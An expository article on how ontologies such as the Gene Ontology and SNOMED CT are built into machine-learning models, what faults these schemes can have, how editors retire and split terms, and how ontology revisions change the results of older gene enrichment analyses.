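# What happens when the human concept scheme built into a model turns out wrong

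## What is a concept scheme, and how is one built into a model?

A concept scheme is a fixed set of categories, with the relations between them, that people supply to a computer model. The International Classification of Diseases, for example, arranges diagnostic codes in a tree that places breast cancer under malignant neoplasms (*War of Ontology Worlds*). A birder's list of wing colours and beak shapes is a simpler concept scheme. Machine-learning models can form their own categories from data, but builders add a human scheme because they want predictions that a doctor or a biologist can read and correct, or because data are scarce and existing knowledge can make up for some of the shortage. The model then depends on categories chosen in advance, some of which may turn out to be wrong. The effect of a wrong category depends a good deal on how the scheme was built into the model.

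### The parts of an ontology

A curated, machine-readable concept scheme is usually called an ontology. In *Evolution of biomedical ontologies and mappings*, Groß, Pruski and Rahm (2016) define one as O = (C, A, R), where C is a set of concepts, A is the attributes that describe each concept (its name, definition and synonyms), and R is the relationships that connect the concepts. They add that biomedical researchers use the word loosely, for anything from a controlled vocabulary to a formal theory with logical constraints. Agent theorists use "ontology" to mean an agent's whole picture of the world, though "world model" is a less confusing name for that.

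The Gene Ontology, a shared catalogue of what genes do in any organism, has all of these parts. Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*, counted 39,906 terms in it. Each term is one category, with a permanent identifier (for example, GO:0005739), a name (mitochondrion), a written definition and, unless it is one of the three roots, a link to at least one broader term. When editors withdraw a term from use, which they call obsoleting it, they keep its identifier, remove its links, and suggest a replacement where they can.

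The two most important kinds of link are "is a" and "part of". "A is a B" means that A is a subtype of B. For example, lyase activity is a catalytic activity. "A is part of B" means that wherever A exists, it exists as part of B, as the mitochondrial membrane is part of the mitochondrial envelope. The terms form a graph rather than a tree because a term can have several parents. Hexose synthesis, for example, is a kind of hexose metabolism and also a kind of monosaccharide synthesis.

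An annotation is a recorded statement that a thing falls under a term. In the Gene Ontology, the thing is a gene product, often a protein, and the curator attaches a reference and a code for the type of evidence. Whatever falls under a term also falls under its parents, their parents, and so on up to the root. In symbols, if x falls under t and t ≤ u, then x falls under u, where t ≤ u means that a chain of is-a and part-of links leads from term t up to term u. A curator who annotates a protein to tyrosine kinase activity therefore doesn't need to annotate it separately to kinase activity.

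The rule does not apply to every kind of link. The Gene Ontology documentation warns against applying it to "has part" links. Receptor tyrosine kinase activity has ATP hydrolysis as a part, but that does not justify filing kinase annotations under ATPase activity. Similarly, a protein that helps regulate glycolysis does not necessarily take part in it. Negative annotations carry over from general terms to more specific ones, as the Gene Ontology's *Introduction to GO annotations* explains, so a protein that lacks protein kinase activity also lacks every more specific kind of it. A missing annotation leaves open whether the term applies to the protein.

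### Four ways into a model

The most direct way is to make the model pass through the concepts. A concept bottleneck model first predicts human-named concepts from the input and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this as

ŷ = f(g(x))

where x is the input, say the pixels of a knee x-ray, g turns it into a list of k concept values ĉ = g(x), and f turns those values into the answer ŷ. The training data are triples: an input, its true concept values c, and its true answer y. In their x-ray task there are ten concepts, among them bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the answer is a grade for the severity of osteoarthritis.

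This layout allows interventions, in which a person using the model corrects a predicted concept value and the model predicts again. Suppose a toy model has just two concepts, each scored from 0 to 3, and f takes their average. For one patient, g gives 2 for bone spurs and 1 for joint narrowing, so the grade is 1.5. The radiologist sees that the supposed spur is an artefact of the image and sets its value to 0. Now f gives 0.5, though neither f nor g has changed. Koh and colleagues note that an intervention alters a value inside the model, and that the concept need not cause the answer in reality for the correction to help. But if the radiologist notices something relevant that the scheme does not list, she has nowhere to enter it.

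Builders can train f and g separately, or together by minimising the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts. If λ is small, training for the answer can shift the concept values away from their meanings. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) notes that even without this shift, graded concept values may carry unintended information about the task, a problem known as leakage.

A concept scheme can also determine how a network is wired. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues, 2025) reviews such networks, which are called "visible" or "biologically informed", though "ontology-wired" is more exact. Each internal unit stands for a gene or a term, and the ontology determines which units may connect. *Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks* (Thapa, Kinali and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule.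 Let W_ji be the weight on the connection from unit i to unit j in the next layer. If term i is a child of term j, training may adjust W_ji; otherwise it stays at 0. Genes feed the specific terms they belong to, and those terms feed their parents, up to the prediction. Numerical signals therefore follow the same paths as annotations do under the inheritance rule. However, the ontology supplies only the connections, without the true concept values that a bottleneck model is trained against, and Thapa and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that a unit will keep the biological meaning of its name.

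The architecture can be entirely ordinary and the scheme can still enter through the training signal. The simplest version uses terms as labels. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro*, which generates reasoned accounts of what a protein does, builds on a model that predicts Gene Ontology terms, and its developers then tuned it by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward, against proteins with known experimental annotations. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, went further and put the relations into the reward as well. They took a graph of medical facts based on the Unified Medical Language System, a large merged vocabulary, and trained a language model on questions whose answers follow from a path through that graph. A right answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one −1. The written reasoning can earn up to 1.5 more, by this formula:

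path reward = 1.2 × coverage + 0.3 (if at least two of the path's entities appear)

Coverage is the share of the path's entities that the reasoning mentions, and a penalty for repetition scales the reward down. A wrong answer whose reasoning names everything on the official path, without undue repetition, gets −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, while a right answer reached by a route the graph lacks gets only 0.1. This may do little harm when the graph is sound, since right answers that follow the path get 1.6. But if the graph is missing the real mechanism, training pushes the model away from that mechanism.

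Finally, people can write a system's goal in the scheme's terms. Koh and colleagues observe that standard concepts often define medical tasks "normatively". For example, bone spurs are part of what osteoarthritis means to a radiologist, and radiologists use the same concepts to grade its severity. If a system were instructed to keep patients' grades low, its goal would make sense only as long as the grade did. A fault in the grade would then misdirect the system's actions, rather than only making its predictions wrong, and if doctors gave up the category altogether, it might be unclear what the system should pursue.

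### What can be wrong with a scheme

The simplest fault is a missing concept, where no term refers to something that matters for the task. *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* (Lee, Minshall and Lau, 2026) classifies the faults of SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary used in over 80 countries, and counts a missing concept as an error of omission. Errors of commission are details that should not be there. In a bottleneck model, if two x-rays share the same value on every concept but deserve different grades, no function f of those values can get both right, however much data it is fitted to. A set of concepts that lacks information needed for the task is called an incomplete concept set.

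A single concept may also cover two things that should be separate. Groß and colleagues describe an anatomy ontology in which a later version splits "limb" into limb, lower limb and upper limb. The old annotations stay true, since a leg is still a limb, but they do not show which of the new terms applies. A term with two unrelated meanings is worse, because there may be no sensible parent term to use instead. SNOMED CT's editors withdraw such terms as "ambiguous". An unsplit concept and a missing one can look the same in the inputs to f, because cases that need different answers have the same values. The repair is different because after a split somebody has to go back and sort the old cases.

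A concept scheme can also contain terms that name nothing useful. *A Realism-Based Approach to the Evolution of Biomedical Ontologies* (Ceusters and Smith, 2006) distinguishes terms that refer to nothing, because their creators were mistaken about what exists, from terms that refer to something real but irrelevant to the ontology's purpose. Both kinds can go unnoticed in a model. In a network wired to match an ontology, the unit for a term that refers to nothing still has genes beneath it, so it can still learn to carry a signal.

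A relation can be wrong even when every term is sound. In the kinase example, if an editor recorded receptor tyrosine kinase activity as part of ATP hydrolysis, when the true relation is "has part", the inheritance rule would also file every protein from the first term under the second. A relation can also be too weak. Lee and colleagues found a Canadian term for a body scan with contrast dye that was placed under a parent that does not mention contrast, although a parent that does was available. Nothing false follows from that link, but a search under the narrower parent could miss the scan.

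### Troubles that are not the scheme's

A wrong annotation is a false statement about one thing, but the terms it uses may be sound. Aleksander and colleagues distinguish errors in annotations from changes to terms when they describe how curators maintain the Gene Ontology. Curators remove or change some annotations because new experiments contradict them, and others because editors have revised the terms. The Gene Ontology leaves a question open when an annotation is missing, so a training set that labels every missing annotation "no" will contain false negatives.

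A poor concept detector is a fault in g. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark for bottleneck models, distinguishes a concept that the model lacks from one that its detector cannot recognise. A rough test is to intervene by replacing every predicted concept with its true value. If the answer becomes right, the error came from the detector, and if it stays wrong, the concept set or f is suspect. The test is most reliable when f was trained on true concept values. If f was trained on predicted values, as Koh and colleagues explain, the corrected values come from a different distribution, which can itself make the answer wrong.

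The world may also have changed since people made the scheme. Ceusters and Smith complain that new versions of ontologies come with very little explanation of the changes. Reality, scientific understanding or the editors' view of what is relevant may have changed, or the editors may just have corrected an encoding mistake, such as a duplicate entry under another spelling. An ontology can even get worse without an edit, if the thing a term refers to disappears. Old records remain true of their time if the world has changed, but they need to be checked again if the scheme was wrong from the start.

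All this assumes that there is something for a scheme to be wrong about. Ceusters and Smith think there is, because they take terms to refer to things in reality. On the rival view, terms refer to concepts held by experts, and the machinery checks only that the whole is consistent. They object that this view provides no way to distinguish a term that belongs in the ontology from one that is irrelevant to its purpose. By their count, it also reduces 15 types of correct and mistaken entries and omissions to five. But they concede that applying their own scheme correctly would require a "god's eye perspective". They therefore treat each new version of an ontology as supplying some of that perspective and score the old version against it. That seems workable, as long as users remember that the newer version may be the mistaken one.

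High accuracy also does not show that a model's scheme is right. Ceusters and Smith suggest that if an application improves after adopting a version with a new entity in it, that entity (or something very like it) is more likely to exist. This is fair, but the evidence is weak, because a model can be accurate for other reasons. A concept may predict the answer only because the two tend to occur together, as swelling and arthritis might. Leakage can let a bottleneck model use information that its concepts do not name. In an ontology-wired network, a typical gene sits under many terms. Thapa and colleagues argue that if the scheme lacks the relevant mechanism, the signal will therefore still reach the output through other units, which will then look important. The test can also share the scheme's errors. Kansal and Jha derive their training questions and rewards from one graph, to keep training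 consistent with evaluation, and the test questions also follow paths through a medical graph. A high score on such a test shows that the model agrees with the graph, including wherever the graph is wrong.

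## How have large biomedical ontologies been corrected?

A test built from a medical graph cannot reveal the graph's own errors, so people have to look for them directly. Editors of the large biomedical ontologies do this and publish the results. Aleksander and colleagues report that editors of the Gene Ontology added 768 terms between its November 2022 and July 2025 releases and made 4,173 obsolete, about a tenth of the total. The ontology has one branch for what a gene product does, another for where it acts, and a third for the larger biological programme it contributes to.

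| Branch | Terms in July 2025 | Added | Made obsolete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular function | 10,155 | 359 | 1,483 |
| Cellular component | 4,052 | 103 | 90 |
| Biological process | 25,699 | 306 | 2,600 |
| Total | 39,906 | 768 | 4,173 |

These totals imply that editors withdrew about 13% of the molecular function terms that existed in 2022 and 9% of the biological process terms, but only 2% of the cellular component terms. The difference is partly due to the editors concentrating their review on functions and processes. It may also be easier to agree about the parts of a cell than about its processes.

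### What the editors removed

Aleksander and colleagues give five common reasons for removing terms but don't count how many terms were removed for each. Some terms described what happens when an experimenter disturbs a gene, such as "negative regulation of necrotic cell death". A gene could easily be filed under that term because more cells die when it is disabled, even though it may have no direct part in controlling cell death.

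Other terms were in the wrong branch. "Histone H2A acetylation" was classified as a biological process, although it is a chemical step that a single enzyme can carry out, which the ontology treats as a molecular function. Editors also withdrew long compound terms, such as "histone H4 acetylation involved in response to DNA damage stimulus". Curators can now express the same meaning by linking separate terms in a GO-CAM, a machine-readable diagram of how gene products act on one another.

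The remaining reasons for removing terms concern chemistry. Editors dropped terms for partial reactions or reaction mechanisms, such as "formation of peptidyl-cystine persulfide by sulphur transfer from free cysteine". They also dropped terms, such as "4,4′-diapophytoene desaturase (4,4′-diapolycopene-forming)", for substrates that no known enzyme acts on specifically or that do not matter in living organisms. Editors removed over 1,000 terms for enzyme activities when they aligned these terms with two outside catalogues of reactions, the Enzyme Commission's list and Rhea.

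Many of these terms described real biology. Enzymes do acetylate histone H2A, for example. The editors objected to the terms' form, level of detail or usefulness, so the figure of a tenth is a poor estimate of how much the ontology had got wrong about biology. Some terms are outright errors, though. *Obsoleting an Existing Ontology Term*, the Ontology Development Kit's instructions for editors, lists standard reasons for making a term obsolete. One is that there is no evidence that the function or process exists, with "molecular hydrogen transport" as an example. Another is that the term describes an assay and not a real process, as "rubidium ion transport" did.

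### From growth to review

For most of its history, the ontology grew. *OnEX* (Hartung, Kirsten and colleagues, 2009) found that the ontology went from 13,163 to 28,250 concepts in five years, while editors deleted or retired only about 25 a month. The half-yearly figures in *Predicting the Extension of Biomedical Ontologies* (Pesquita and Couto, 2012) add up to about 19,500 insertions and 1,000 deletions from January 2005 to January 2012. The growth came from curators, who asked for a new term when they read a paper and found none for its result.

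By 2020, editors of the Gene Ontology were removing more terms than they added. Carbon, Douglass and colleagues (2020), in *The Gene Ontology resource*, report that over two years editors created 672 terms, made 661 obsolete and merged 752 into others. From 2022 to 2025, they retired more than five terms for each one they added. Aleksander and colleagues explain that for the last five years editors have put more effort into top-down review, going through existing terms, and sometimes whole branches, with specialists. They withdraw terms that complicate the structure unnecessarily, duplicate others, or have few or inconsistent annotations. Requests for new terms still come in, but more slowly, because the ontology is reasonably complete in most areas of biology.

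The two ways of working reveal different faults. Curators discover a missing concept when they cannot find a term for it. But a curator who annotates one paper at a time is unlikely to notice that two terms overlap, or that colleagues use the same term in different senses, because each annotation looks fine by itself.

Editors can also correct a link between two terms without changing the terms themselves. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Ontology meeting 2022-10-24* (2022) contains a plan to separate the processes of cells from those of whole organisms. Walking and cell motility had both come under "locomotion", although they use different molecular mechanisms. Carbon and colleagues describe a link that placed protein citrullination, which modifies an amino acid within a protein, under the synthesis of free citrulline. Editors removed the link after a check for implausible pairs of annotations.

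Removing a single link from an ontology can remove many annotations. *Understanding how and why the Gene Ontology and its annotations evolve* (Huntley, Sawford and colleagues, 2014) describes a link from a kind of transcription factor activity to the process of DNA-dependent transcription. Editors removed it in November 2011 because they had decided that proteins with this activity are not always directly involved in transcription. About 2,500 annotations to transcription that had depended on the link then disappeared.

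### The histone split

DNA winds around proteins called histones. Cells attach chemical tags to histones, such as methyl or acetyl groups, that help control which genes are active. The Gene Ontology used to have a term "methylated histone binding", which curators could apply to any protein that attaches to a histone with a methyl tag. It also had a matching term for acetylated histones and several related terms.

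The trouble was that proteins bind histones for different reasons. Biologists distinguish writers, which add a tag, erasers, which take one off, and readers, which recognise a tag that is already there. An eraser has to bind the tagged histone to work on it, and a reader has to bind it to recognise it, so the old term fitted both. Aleksander and colleagues explain that the binding terms did not capture enough of the biological relevance of the binding. Editors therefore withdrew them in favour of terms for the three activities. For the lysine at position 36 of histone H3, known as H3K36, these include:

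- histone H3K36 methyltransferase activity (a writer)
- histone H3K36me3 reader activity (a reader of the form with three methyl groups)
- histone H3K36 demethylase activity (an eraser)

The new terms specify the role of the contact. The histone is the substrate of a writer or an eraser, meaning the molecule the enzyme acts on. A reader instead contacts the histone as an adaptor, which brings molecules together. The ontology now has over 200 terms for modifying and reading histones.

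No simple rule could convert the old annotations, because the term "methylated histone binding" did not specify which activity a protein had, so curators reviewed over 2,000 annotations by hand. Their general practice is to move an annotation to another term wherever they can.

The term "limb" remained as a parent term after it was split, but the editors withdrew the histone binding terms altogether. Many of the old annotations were presumably true, since a protein that reads a methyl tag does bind a methylated histone. Huntley and colleagues warn users that the removal of an annotation does not imply that it was incorrect. A model trained on the old labels could therefore have learned something true about these proteins and still be unable to distinguish those that read a methyl tag from those that remove it.

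### Cimino's requirements

Medical informaticians had worked out rules for this kind of change long before. Cimino's *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century* (1998) lists twelve requirements, which Lee and colleagues describe as foundational for clinical terminologies. Six bear on correction, and the other six concern coverage and arrangement: enough content, more than one parent where needed, formal definitions, several levels of detail, consistent views for different users, and information about the context in which people use a concept.

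Cimino wanted each concept to have exactly one meaning, and no two concepts to share a meaning. "MI" fails because it could stand for myocardial infarction, mitral insufficiency or medical informatics. Editors must also never change a concept's meaning after creating it. They can rename "pacemaker" as "implantable pacemaker" when they add a second kind, because the old concept still means the same thing. But they must not rename "non-A-non-B hepatitis" as "hepatitis C", since a patient who received the older diagnosis in 1980 may not have had hepatitis C. They must also keep the old concept, even if doctors no longer use it.

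Identifiers should carry no meaning. If the code 1280 marks a concept as a child of 1200, editors cannot move the concept elsewhere without breaking the coding system. Such a decimal code also allows only ten concepts at one level.

Editors should also remove catch-all terms such as "not elsewhere classified". If a list contains hepatitis A, hepatitis B and "other hepatitis", adding hepatitis C narrows the meaning of "other hepatitis" even though nobody has edited that term. Records coded as "other hepatitis" before and after the change are then no longer comparable. (Non-A-non-B hepatitis is also defined by exclusion, but its meaning can stay the same because it excludes a fixed pair.) A classifier with an "other" category has the same problem.

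Adding a term can also create a second way to record the same thing. If a vocabulary lacks "left lower lobe pneumonia", a doctor may record "pneumonia" with the modifier "left lower lobe". After editors add the combined term, old and new records of the same illness look different. Cimino thought this was inevitable in a good vocabulary and wanted formal definitions that would let a computer recognise the two forms as equivalent.

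The remaining requirement is that a vocabulary should "evolve gracefully". Editors should describe what they changed and why, so that users can tell good reasons, such as refinement or finding a duplicate, from bad ones, such as reusing an old code for something new.

### Retiring a term

Editors of the Gene Ontology and related ontologies follow similar rules. *Principle: Stability of Term Meaning*, from the OBO Foundry, a group of ontology developers with common standards, requires editors to create a new term, with a new identifier, whenever a new definition would substantially change which things an existing term refers to. Learning more about those things does not require a new term. If a study finds 2,000 more proteins that carry a phosphate group, "phosphoprotein" stays as it is, because they are further examples of the same thing.

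Developers decide case by case what counts as a minor change. Huntley and colleagues counted 54 edits to the term "apoptotic process", a form of programmed cell death. Most were small, such as new synonyms, but some refined the definition to clarify the term's scope. A permanent identifier is therefore good evidence that a term still means roughly what it did, but its exact scope may have changed.

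Before retiring a term, a Gene Ontology editor checks whether curators or other terms use it, announces the proposal, and allows at least a week for objections. The editor then marks the term obsolete and reconnects the terms it linked. For example, if A is part of B and B is part of C, A becomes directly part of C when B is retired. The obsolete term keeps its written definition.

How an editor points to a successor determines what users can then do with old annotations. "Replaced by" gives one term that a program can substitute automatically, while "consider" gives candidates that a person has to assess. In an example from Huntley and colleagues, editors replaced "apoptosis inhibitor activity", which described a process despite its name, with "negative regulation of apoptotic process", because any gene product that fitted the old term also fits the new one. *Looking up obsoleted entities*,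 part of the manual for the software toolkit OAK, shows the entry for "ribosomal chaperone activity", which offers three candidates because the term had mixed up a class of gene products with a process. Editors who split a term will usually need "consider", because no single successor is right for all the old cases.

Until 2022 editors could also merge two terms. The losing identifier became an alternative identifier of the winner, and the losing name became a synonym. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Merging Ontology Terms* asks editors to check the consequences first:

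- **Annotations.** If curators have used the losing term in a different sense from the winning one, the editor should consider obsoletion or ask for a review.
- **Other terms.** If X merges into Y, "regulation of X" has to merge into "regulation of Y" as well.
- **Subsets and species.** The losing term may appear in a condensed edition of the ontology, or in a rule about which organisms a term applies to.
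- **Outside databases.** Their maintainers may map their own entries to the losing term automatically, and need to know.

Editors usually keep the term with the better name, definition or position, though they may also prefer the older or more heavily used one.

Even a carefully done merge loses information, because the absorbed term no longer has its own entry. At the October 2022 meeting, one editor preferred obsoletion with "replaced by" because merges seemed to confuse users. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Ontology meeting 2022-11-28* (2022) records the objections that obsoletion is more work for editors and that the extra announcements might amount to spam. The change still went ahead, and Aleksander and colleagues confirm that merging stopped in 2022.

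When a term is retired, the pointer to its replacement also has to be kept up to date. Gene Ontology editors had retired GO:0048126 in favour of GO:0030722. When someone later tried to merge GO:0030722 into GO:0007312, an automatic check failed because GO:0048126 now pointed to an identifier without an entry of its own. The fix was to point GO:0048126 to GO:0007312 instead.

Instead of retiring a term, editors can keep it in the ontology but bar curators from applying it directly, as they have done with some terms since 2012. "Response to stress", for example, is too general for manual use, since a curator should always be able to tell the type of stress from the paper. Editors can also reinstate an obsolete term by following the procedure in the Gene Ontology Consortium's *Restoring an Obsolete Ontology Term*.

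Dated releases let users recover an earlier version of the scheme. The Gene Ontology has monthly releases, and by 2020 Carbon and colleagues had made 15 years of them available in one format. This helps only if users record which release they used. Aleksander and colleagues ask them to do so, partly because later changes can alter the results of an analysis. The rules for making corrections are still changing. The OBO Foundry (2025) reported in January that the handling of obsolete terms had dominated its editorial group's recent discussions.

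### SNOMED CT's reasons and links

SNOMED CT is harder to correct because doctors have used its concepts to describe patients. Nobody can re-examine a patient as he was when the doctor described him, whereas a curator who is unsure about a protein can reread the paper. The editors withdraw a concept by making it inactive, and Lee and colleagues note that the editors usually record a reason, such as "outdated".

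They can also link the inactive concept to active ones. *A method for encoding clinical datasets with SNOMED CT* describes six such links as of 2010: "same as", "replaced by", "may be a", "was a", "moved to" and "moved from". "Same as" links to an active concept with an equivalent meaning. "May be a" is the closest to the Gene Ontology's "consider". *A Validation Tool (VaPCE) for Postcoordinated SNOMED CT Expressions* gives an example of "replaced by", in which "unfamiliar environment" as a clinical finding replaced "unfamiliar environment" as a type of environment. The words are the same, but the concept has moved to another part of the scheme and has a new identifier.

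Some inactive concepts have no current equivalent. *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT*, a paper on defining patient groups for research, uses a table from the English health service that grades links from old concepts to new ones on a scale of 0 to 3. A grade of 0 means that everything under the old concept certainly falls under the new one, while a 3 means that the old concept had at least two distinct meanings. This scale seems more useful for relabelling training data than a choice between "replaced by" and "consider", because it lets the person relabelling decide how much risk to accept.

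Editors of the OBO ontologies can record a reason for a change, but they don't have to. Some of the ontologies use standard codes for these reasons. Mondo's *Merging and obsoleting*, a guide for editors of a disease ontology, includes "out of scope", "term split" and "terms merged". But "term split" doesn't explain why the editors split the term. Biologists may have discovered that one disease was two, or doctors may have wanted a finer distinction.

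### Recording why a term changed

Ceusters and Smith wanted editors to mark whether each change to an ontology reflected a change in reality, scientific understanding, relevance or encoding. Editors removed "molecular hydrogen transport" because of scientific understanding, since evidence for it was lacking. The changes involving physiologically irrelevant substrates look like a matter of relevance. The histone split is harder to classify, because the binding was real and the editors never denied it, but they came to think that the reason for the binding mattered more.

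The reason a term was removed matters to anyone who trained a model on the old version of the ontology. If the term referred to nothing, every positive label under it was false, but if it was merely irrelevant, the labels may all be true, and the builder can keep or drop them.

Ceusters and Smith also proposed a way to score revisions, in which each kind of faulty entry counts as a number of errors. Suppose editors find that, because of an encoding mistake, a term doesn't refer to what they intended. They fix it and claim an improvement of one error. In the next version, they conclude that the thing never existed and delete the term. Under the scoring table, the "fixed" entry now counts as three errors and the original as four, so the deletion is an improvement of three over the second version and four over the first. The editors then have to revise their earlier claim. The score measures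 how much they believe they have improved the ontology, so it can change again if their beliefs change.

Editors have only partly adopted the idea. *Would SNOMED CT benefit from realism-based ontology evolution?* found that the vocabulary's history mechanism only partially distinguishes changes in reality from changes in understanding. Pesquita and Couto, who use a similar list of causes, thought that biomedical ontologies change mainly because of new information and the correction of mistakes. Their explanation fits the Gene Ontology's years of growth better than its recent removals, many of which seem to have been made for relevance and tidiness.

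### Should an ontology mirror reality or serve its users?

A dispute about what terms are for underlies this record-keeping. In *From concepts to clinical reality* (2006), Smith criticised Cimino's approach, among others, for not tying terms to things in the world. If a term stands for a concept that experts share, they can all agree and still be wrong. Cimino replied in *In defense of the Desiderata* that terminologies need both concepts and "universals", the realists' name for the general kinds that things really fall into.

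*Adding a Little Reality to Building Ontologies for Biology* (2010) makes the sharper objection that the realists' distinctive claim, that categories exist independently of us, cannot supply a method for building ontologies. Conceptualists disagree with that claim and take categories to be products of social agreement. But both camps accept that there is a world independent of our minds and that experiments reveal it, so advice to base an ontology on data is a truism. In the same year, Smith and Ceusters answered another philosophical critic in *Ontological realism*, pointing out that several groups of life scientists were already using their method.

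That reply shows that the method is workable, but scientists could find its rules useful even if the philosophy is false. The two camps' rules also overlap a good deal. Cimino forbids editors to change a concept's meaning, and the OBO Foundry forbids them to change what a term refers to. Either rule would stop them from renaming non-A-non-B hepatitis as hepatitis C. Ceusters and Smith themselves consider users' needs, since they want an ontology to represent only the parts of reality relevant to its purpose.

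Some terms are useful even though they may not correspond to any natural kind. Non-A-non-B hepatitis, for example, was a diagnosis by elimination, and its patients need not have had one disease in common. Ceusters and Smith could keep the term, though a strict realist might want to remove it, because they also let terms refer to "defined classes", and patients with hepatitis of neither type A nor type B do form such a class. They could keep it as long as nobody mistook the class for a single disease.

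The Gene Ontology's editors have removed terms for processes that do not exist. They have also reduced the number of accurate but near-identical terms, partly because users complained of getting too many of them in their results. Realists, who hold that categories exist independently of us, are right that these are different kinds of correction, because only the first gives anyone a reason to doubt the biology in the old annotations. But an editor can record which kind of correction was made without settling whether realism is true.

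## What happens to work that relied on an earlier version?

When editors correct an ontology, the papers and models that relied on the earlier version stay as they were. Researchers have repeated thousands of old analyses with newer releases of the Gene Ontology to see how much the results change. Most were enrichment analyses, the ontology's main use.

### Testing a list of genes

An experiment often produces a list of genes, such as those that become more active in infected cells. Enrichment analysis tests whether more of these genes fall under a given term than chance would explain. Hale, Thapa and Ghersi (2019), in *FunSet*, give the usual formula:

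P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(K, x) × C(N − K, n − x) / C(N, n), summed from x = k to the smaller of K and n

N is the number of genes in the background set, K is how many of those fall under the term, n is the number of genes on the list, and k is how many of the listed genes fall under the term. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a things.

Suppose a biologist studies 20 genes, five of which fall under "immune response". Her experiment picks out four genes, three of which are immune genes. There are 4,845 possible lists of four genes. Of these, 150 contain exactly three immune genes and five contain four, so the probability of getting at least three by chance is 155/4,845, or 3.2%. That is below the usual 5% threshold, so she reports that her list is enriched for immune response.

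Now suppose that curators annotate more genes to the term, while her list stays the same:

| Version of the annotations | Genes under the term | Of these, on her list | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 3 | 3.2% |
| Three unlisted genes added | 8 | 3 | 15.3% |
| The fourth listed gene added | 6 | 4 | 0.3% |

Three new annotations to genes she didn't select are enough to make her result no longer statistically significant. A real analysis tests thousands of terms, so researchers also adjust the significance threshold for the number of tests.

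### Old gene lists, new versions

An analysis can also miss something because the ontology has no term for it. Biologists have known since 1981 that the body responds to influenza by producing interferon-gamma, a signalling protein, but editors did not add the term "response to interferon-gamma" to the Gene Ontology until March 2008. In *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology* (2018), Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues tested a list of 967 genes whose activity changes during influenza, and the term was not significant with any version from before 2012. Adding it made no difference to this analysis for about four years because curators had annotated too few genes to it. Until 2011 it covered just 15 genes, two of them on the influenza list. By 2012 it covered 87 and became significant.

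The same list had four significant terms in 2004, none related to immunity, and 112 in 2015. A list for pancreatic cancer went from zero to 81.

Tomczak and colleagues analyzed 104 gene lists covering 92 diseases with different versions of the ontology and its annotations. They compared each result with the March 2015 version using the Jaccard index, which is the number of terms significant in both analyses divided by the number significant in either. When they held the annotations at January 2015 and went back to the 2004 ontology, the median overlap was 0.27. When they held the ontology at 2015 and used annotations from 2010 or earlier, it was between 0.04 and 0.1. Changes in the annotations thus altered the results more than changes in the ontology did.

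Jacobson, Sedeño-Cortés and Pavlidis (2018) were more optimistic in *Monitoring changes in the Gene Ontology and their impact on genomic data*. They built GOtrack, a database of past versions, and used it to analyse 2,573 gene lists from published experiments twice, first with the version closest to each list's publication date and then with the version from January 2018. The mean number of significant terms per list rose from 21 to 110.

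Some terms turn up in many analyses, so even unrelated results can overlap. To judge whether a result was still recognisable, they compared the old result for one list with the new result for another list picked at random, 1,000 times. They counted a list as stable if its own old and new results overlapped more than the results in 95% of these mismatched pairs. By this standard, 53% of the lists were stable. The figure was 71% for lists up to 10 years old, 55% for those between 10 and 12 years old, and 38% for the oldest, which went back 16 years.

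This is a low bar. Jacobson and colleagues point out that even a Jaccard index of about 0.01 could count as significantly similar. This is partly because the lists can differ in length. If a list had 21 significant terms and later had 110, the index could be at most 21/110, or 0.19, even if every original term survived. But the low bar also makes the failures more worrying, because for almost half the lists, the old and new results were not clearly more alike than results from two unrelated experiments.

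The oldest study, *Impact of ontology evolution on functional analyses* (Groß, Hartung and colleagues, 2012), is also the most reassuring. The researchers re-analysed two datasets on genes that show signs of positive selection, one from primates and one from rodents. The rodent data had 23 significant terms with the 2007 version of the ontology, and only eight of these were left in 2010. The primate results changed less. The researchers also grouped significant terms into regions by joining any that were one link apart in the ontology, and counted two regions as matching if they shared at least one term. All four primate regions from 2007 had a match in 2010, and the researchers concluded that enrichment results tend to be "surprisingly stable".

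Grouping makes sense because a biologist would draw much the same conclusion from a term as from its immediate parent. However, a large region can match another because of a single shared term, even if all its other terms have changed.

### Why the studies disagree

How much of an old result appears to survive depends heavily on the measure. Hale and colleagues ran one list of suspected cancer genes with the 2013 and 2018 versions. The newer version gave 630 significant terms, 364 of them new. It dropped 64 old terms, so 266 of the original 330, or 81%, survived. The Jaccard index is 266/694, or 0.38, because every new term lowers it. Groß and colleagues used the Dice index, which is twice the number of shared terms divided by the sum of the two totals. For the data above, it is 0.55.

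The studies also cover different lengths of time. Groß and colleagues used 2007, the middle of their period, as the reference, so they never compared versions more than four years apart. Tomczak and colleagues compared versions up to 11 years apart and argue that small yearly changes had added up. In the GOtrack figures, stability falls steadily with a list's age, which supports their argument.

The two studies also differ in realism. For their overall consistency figures, Tomczak and colleagues combined old annotations with the 2015 ontology, or the reverse. This helps separate the two causes, but nobody in 2004 could have run such an analysis. Jacobson and colleagues always matched the ontology to annotations from the same time, so their results are closer to what a reader of an old paper wants to know.

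The studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. The broad theme of a result often survives for a few years, while the exact list of terms does not, and after a decade even the theme may be hard to recognise. Pitarch, Chagoyen and colleagues (2025) observe in *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations* that older evaluations tend to be more optimistic about stability than recent ones. They also complain that evaluations often fail to separate the effects of the ontology and the annotations. Groß and colleagues did separate them and got a different answer for each dataset. Changing only the annotations barely affected the primate results (a Dice index of 0.97) but halved the agreement for rodents (0.5). Changing only the ontology gave 0.7 for primates and 0.84 for rodents.

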